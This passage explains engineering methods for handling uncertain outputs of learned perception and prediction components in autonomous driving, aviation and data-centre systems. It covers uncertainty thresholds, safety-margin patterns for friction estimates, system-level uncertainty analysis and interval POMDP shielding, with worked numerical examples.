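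The best threshold depends on what an error would cost at that moment. If the fallback is always safe but inconvenient, accepting a reading with error probability u is worthwhile when

u × (cost of an error) < cost of the fallback

If a wrong limit on an empty motorway is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the car can use its readings in dry weather and light rain. Beside a school, where a wrong limit might be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, the threshold is 1% and the car can use only its dry-weather readings. Few engineers would weigh an injury against a fallback in this way, but any fixed threshold implies such a ratio.

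If the bound hovered around the threshold, the car would switch back and forth between accepting and rejecting readings, like the pedestrian detector of Gerber and colleagues at the border between two leaves. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the car might reject readings once the bound exceeds 3% and accept them again only when it falls below 2%.

### Four patterns for uncertain inputs

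Some functions cannot discard an uncertain value. A car that follows another in a platoon, for example, always needs a distance to keep, even if one of the quantities used to calculate it is uncertain. *Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues, 2021) develops one way to handle such a quantity. It also argues that a learned model is a reasonable way to estimate road friction, provided that engineers solve the safety problem. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) extends this work to four patterns.

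The safety constraint is that the current distance must never be smaller than the safe distance, for which they use a published formula:

d_safe = v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + a ρ)² / (2 b_F) − v_L² / (2 b_L)

The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance. The follower drives at speed v_F, may accelerate at rate a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at rate b_F. The last term is the braking distance of the leader, which drives at v_L and brakes at no more than b_L. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

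The leader's deceleration cannot exceed g × μ, where μ is the friction between its tyres and the road. Underestimating μ is dangerous here, because the follower then underestimates how hard the leader can brake and leaves too small a gap. For the follower's own braking, the danger is overestimating μ. A wrapper for a friction model used for both purposes would therefore need a separate bound for each.

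Let both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and let the acceptable error probability be 1%. A learned model predicts a friction of 0.60, and engineers have checked 1,000 calibration cases in the same leaf. All numbers in this example are invented:

| Value used for μ | Cases in which the true friction was higher | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15 | 3.1% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1.6% |
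| 0.80 | 0 | 0.69% |
| 1.10 | physically impossible | 0% |

The first pattern, the uncertainty supervisor, works with a single value and its bound:

1. It receives the value 0.70, which already includes a fixed margin of 0.10, and the bound of 3.1%.
2. It compares the bound with the threshold of 1%.
3. Because the bound is too high, it replaces 0.70 with the worst case of 1.10.
4. The distance calculation now assumes that the leader can stop in 18.5 metres instead of 29.1, so the follower keeps 10.6 metres more distance.

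The safety margin selector uses the whole table instead:

1. It receives all the values with their bounds.
2. It looks for the lowest value whose bound is at most 1%, which is 0.80.
3. The distance calculation assumes that the leader can stop in 25.5 metres, so the follower keeps only 3.6 metres more than it would for 0.70.

Both patterns meet the 1% target, but the supervisor has to go directly to the worst case. The margin selector needs a wrapper that counts errors separately for each margin. For 99.9% confidence that all three calculated bounds hold together, each needs a confidence level of about 99.97%. This raises the bound for 0.80 to 0.80%, which is still within the target.

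The other two patterns are adaptive versions, in which the threshold depends on the situation. If a driver is watching and the threshold rises to 2%, the adaptive margin selector can use 0.75. Groß and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 limits this freedom by forbidding developers to divide driving into so many narrow situations that each one appears harmless enough for a lower safety level.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) treats these patterns as variations of one, "value overriding", in which a safe value replaces uncertain data. The pattern works only where engineers can identify a safe value. They can derive one for friction from physics, but no single speed limit is safe on every road, because driving at 30 km/h on a motorway is also dangerous.

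When several inputs are uncertain, engineers have to divide the acceptable error probability among them. Suppose two inputs each get half of the 1%, and their bounds are 0.6% and 0.1%. A supervisor would override the first input, although the total of 0.7% is acceptable. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying one pattern to the resulting safe distance. They leave open how errors in different inputs, or at successive moments, depend on each other.

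### How much distance do the patterns save?

Groß and colleagues compared the patterns in a simulation of two vehicles driving at 60 to 80 km/h. They accepted an error probability of 1 in 100,000 when a driver was supervising, which they assumed to be half the time, and 1 in a million otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average safe distances were:

| Treatment of the leader's friction | Average safe distance |
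|---|---|
| Worst case of 1.10 at all times | 14.7 m |
| Learned estimate, same uncertainty in every situation | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m |

The best pattern saved 4.3 metres, or 29%. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the saving was the same but made up only 13% of the longer distance.

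Using a range of values saved about two metres. Adapting the threshold saved only 0.3 metres, because the assumed normal distribution has very thin tails. An error probability of 1 in 100,000 requires a margin of 4.3 standard deviations, and 1 in a million requires 4.8, so a threshold ten times stricter makes the margin only about a tenth larger. With a less accurate friction model, the margins can become so large that the estimate is useless. For example, with a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the patterns had no advantage over the worst case.

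The simulation included no learned model or wrapper. The researchers assumed the accuracy of the friction estimates, and their assumed weather frequencies add up to 465 days a year instead of 365. A wrapper would need millions of error-free cases to support a bound of 1 in a million, whereas the simulation calculates such probabilities directly from the assumed curve.

A real platoon could not adopt the safe distances from the simulation, because they are too short for snow. They imply that the follower always brakes at about 6.4 m/s², but on snow, with the assumed friction of 0.41, tyres allow only about 4.0 m/s². A slippery road in the simulation therefore lengthens the leader's braking distance but not the follower's. The comparison still shows which pattern makes better use of an estimate.

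### Good estimates in a badly designed system

A car can receive correct bounds and still respond to them badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of a camera's outputs have a high bound. One car slows gently in these cases and gets into a dangerous situation in 0.1% of them. Another brakes hard, which surprises the drivers behind, and gets into danger in 2% of them. If both cars are in danger in 0.05% of the remaining cases, the overall rates are

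0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.055%

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.245%

The second car is in danger more than four times as often with exactly the same wrapper.

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, use a more general form of this calculation. Let C be the cost of the system's behaviour, c the highest acceptable cost, z the type of situation and l a description of how a component's stated uncertainty relates to its error. Then

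P(C > c) = Σ_z Σ_l P(C > c | l, z) × P(l | z) × P(z)

The first factor describes how well the rest of the system copes, and the second describes the component. If engineers know the first factor and how common each situation is, they can work out which combinations of uncertainty and error they can tolerate from the component. A planner that copes well with poor estimates can work with a less accurate component than a sensitive planner can.

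They applied the method to a driving system, using 12,452 cases from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. A neural network predicts the path of the nearest vehicle, a planner chooses a path for the car, and a controller refines it. They built two planners that use the network's uncertainty. When uncertainty is high, the first keeps the car further from that vehicle, and the second gives more weight to staying in its lane.

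They also tried two measures of uncertainty. One is the spread of the most likely predicted path, and the other is how undecided the network is between different manoeuvres. The next table compares the resulting costs with those of a system that knows the other vehicle's true future path. Lower is better, and negative values are better than that reference:

| Planner | Uncertainty measure | Safety cost × 100 | Overall driving cost × 100 |
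|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | none | 0.46 | 1.44 |
| Keeps away | spread of likeliest path | 0.38 | −0.76 |
| Keeps away | choice of manoeuvre | −2.63 | 2.90 |
| Stays in lane | spread of likeliest path | 7.77 | −0.49 |
| Stays in lane | choice of manoeuvre | 8.28 | −0.19 |

Staying in the lane made the safety cost much worse than ignoring uncertainty did, with either measure, even though it is a sensible default. The planner that keeps away was safest with the measure that gave it the worst overall driving cost. The safety cost depends only on the smallest distance to other vehicles, so if the distances are in metres, these averages differ by less than 11 centimetres, though an average can hide a few dangerous cases.

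The second test used a Boeing system that looks for vehicles on a runway before an aircraft lands. A neural network detects objects in camera images, and a tracker decides whether each object is real. The simplest tracker that used the network's confidence scores had a higher miss rate (0.286) than one that ignored them (0.217). A tracker that combined scores over time, using statistics from earlier data, lowered the miss rate to 0.204 but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.048 to 0.079. It was also much less sensitive to badly calibrated scores than the simplest tracker.

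The scores in these tests are not wrapper bounds, and a component with dependable bounds might have given better results. The analysis also evaluates one planned path at a time. A car that slows down changes what its camera sees next, and Deglurkar and colleagues leave such feedback to future work.

### Carrying intervals into control

A controller can calculate which actions remain safe for every error probability that the data allow, instead of comparing one bound with a threshold. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) does this with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a system that moves between states the controller must infer from imperfect observations.

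They use labelled data to count how often the perception model gave each possible output o in each true state s, then calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability Z(o | s). A wrapper instead bounds the probability of an error given the output, so developers cannot use its bound here directly. Starting from the true state helps because Z(o | s) does not change when a new controller takes the car into some states more often.

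The controller keeps a belief, which is the probability that it assigns to each state. After each output, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule. For two states, with belief b in the first, the new belief is

b′ = b Z(o | 1) / [b Z(o | 1) + (1 − b) Z(o | 2)]

In the paper's numerical example, b lies between 40% and 60%. One can picture state 1 as a clear road and state 2 as a blocked one, with the camera model reporting "clear". The probability of this report is between 70% and 90% if the road is clear, and between 20% and 40% if it is blocked. The least favourable combination gives

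b′ = 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and the most favourable gives 87%. If driving on is safe only on a clear road and the shield requires a probability of at least 60%, it blocks the action. A controller that used the middle of each range would calculate 73% and drive on.

With many states and a long series of outputs, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to calculate. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a simpler, larger set and find the worst case by linear programming. As a result, the shield may block an action unnecessarily, but it never allows one that the exact calculation would block.

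The guarantee has two levels. If every true probability lies within its interval, each action the shield allows is acceptable with at least the chosen probability, here 60%. An action is acceptable if a second shield, designed for a controller that knows the true state, would allow it. The union bound gives the confidence that all the intervals are correct. With ten states and ten outputs there are 100 intervals, so each needs 99.99% confidence for 99% overall. Together, the two levels give a safety guarantee for a limited number of steps.

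Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated tasks, including steering an aircraft along a runway's centre line by camera. The shield and its variants improved safety over existing methods. The shield was most useful where fixed probabilities were too optimistic and where a method that only considers which outputs are possible was too coarse. The full calculation was practical only for the smaller models. A variant that samples possible beliefs could handle larger ones, but it lacks the same guarantee.

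The guarantee also requires an exact model of how the system moves, and it assumes that each output depends only on the current state. Repeated images of one faded sign can violate this assumption. Suppose the model misreads 5% of signs, with an interval from 3% to 8%, but repeats an error in the next image 90% of the time. After the first error, the probability of another is far above the interval. The controller would count the second wrong reading as independent evidence and assign a higher probability to the wrong sign.

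### Trials in industry

Of the published work on wrappers, the project with the engineering company IAV comes closest to industrial use. According to Fraunhofer IESE, developers can use the estimates to identify uncertain situations early and change the design, and a running system can use them to manage risk, so that it does not always have to assume the worst case. IAV's staff learned the method, but no published result from the project shows a vehicle changing its behaviour in response to a bound, or how often such a change would have prevented an error.

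In *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026) built data-centre systems that reject a prediction and use a safer method when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They tested this on planning the capacity of new servers, managing a cluster of computers, and deciding which storage requests to admit.

The server task used 1.2 million measurements from four types of Google server. Six ordinary models predicted how much memory bandwidth a server would use, with average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on those types. On a fifth type, called Amber, which was not in the training data, the errors rose to between 56% and 94%. The researchers then trained a Bayesian neural network, which also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. In one experiment they trained it on only two server types:

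| New server type | Average prediction error | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 GB/s |
| Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 GB/s |
| Amber | not given (47% after training on four types) | 15 GB/s |

A threshold between 3.4 and 15 GB/s would accept the predictions for Jade and Opal and send Amber to a detailed simulator. The network's uncertainty was low for the two new types that resembled the old ones and high for the third, which did not. A rule that rejected every new server would not separate them. But only one type in the experiment was very different, so the result does not show how the method would treat a server with an uncertainty of 8 GB/s. Gohil and colleagues leave designers to set the threshold according to how much error they can tolerate.

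The time available determined which fallback was practical. A server designer can wait hours for a simulator, so the system can start it after rejecting a prediction. Cluster management has only milliseconds, so a simple fallback runs alongside the model so that its answer is ready if needed. Storage requests have a limit of microseconds, and only the fastest way of estimating uncertainty was usable. A car at 100 km/h travels almost three metres in a tenth of a second, so when it rejects a camera reading, its time limit is closer to the cluster's than to the server designer's.

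The study shows that fallback triggered by uncertainty can work in real computing tasks. It does not test wrappers, and the standard deviations have no confidence level like that of a leaf bound. A poor prediction about a server can waste money or slow customers' programs, but the designer can usually correct it later. A car's fallback has to be safe the first time, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake.
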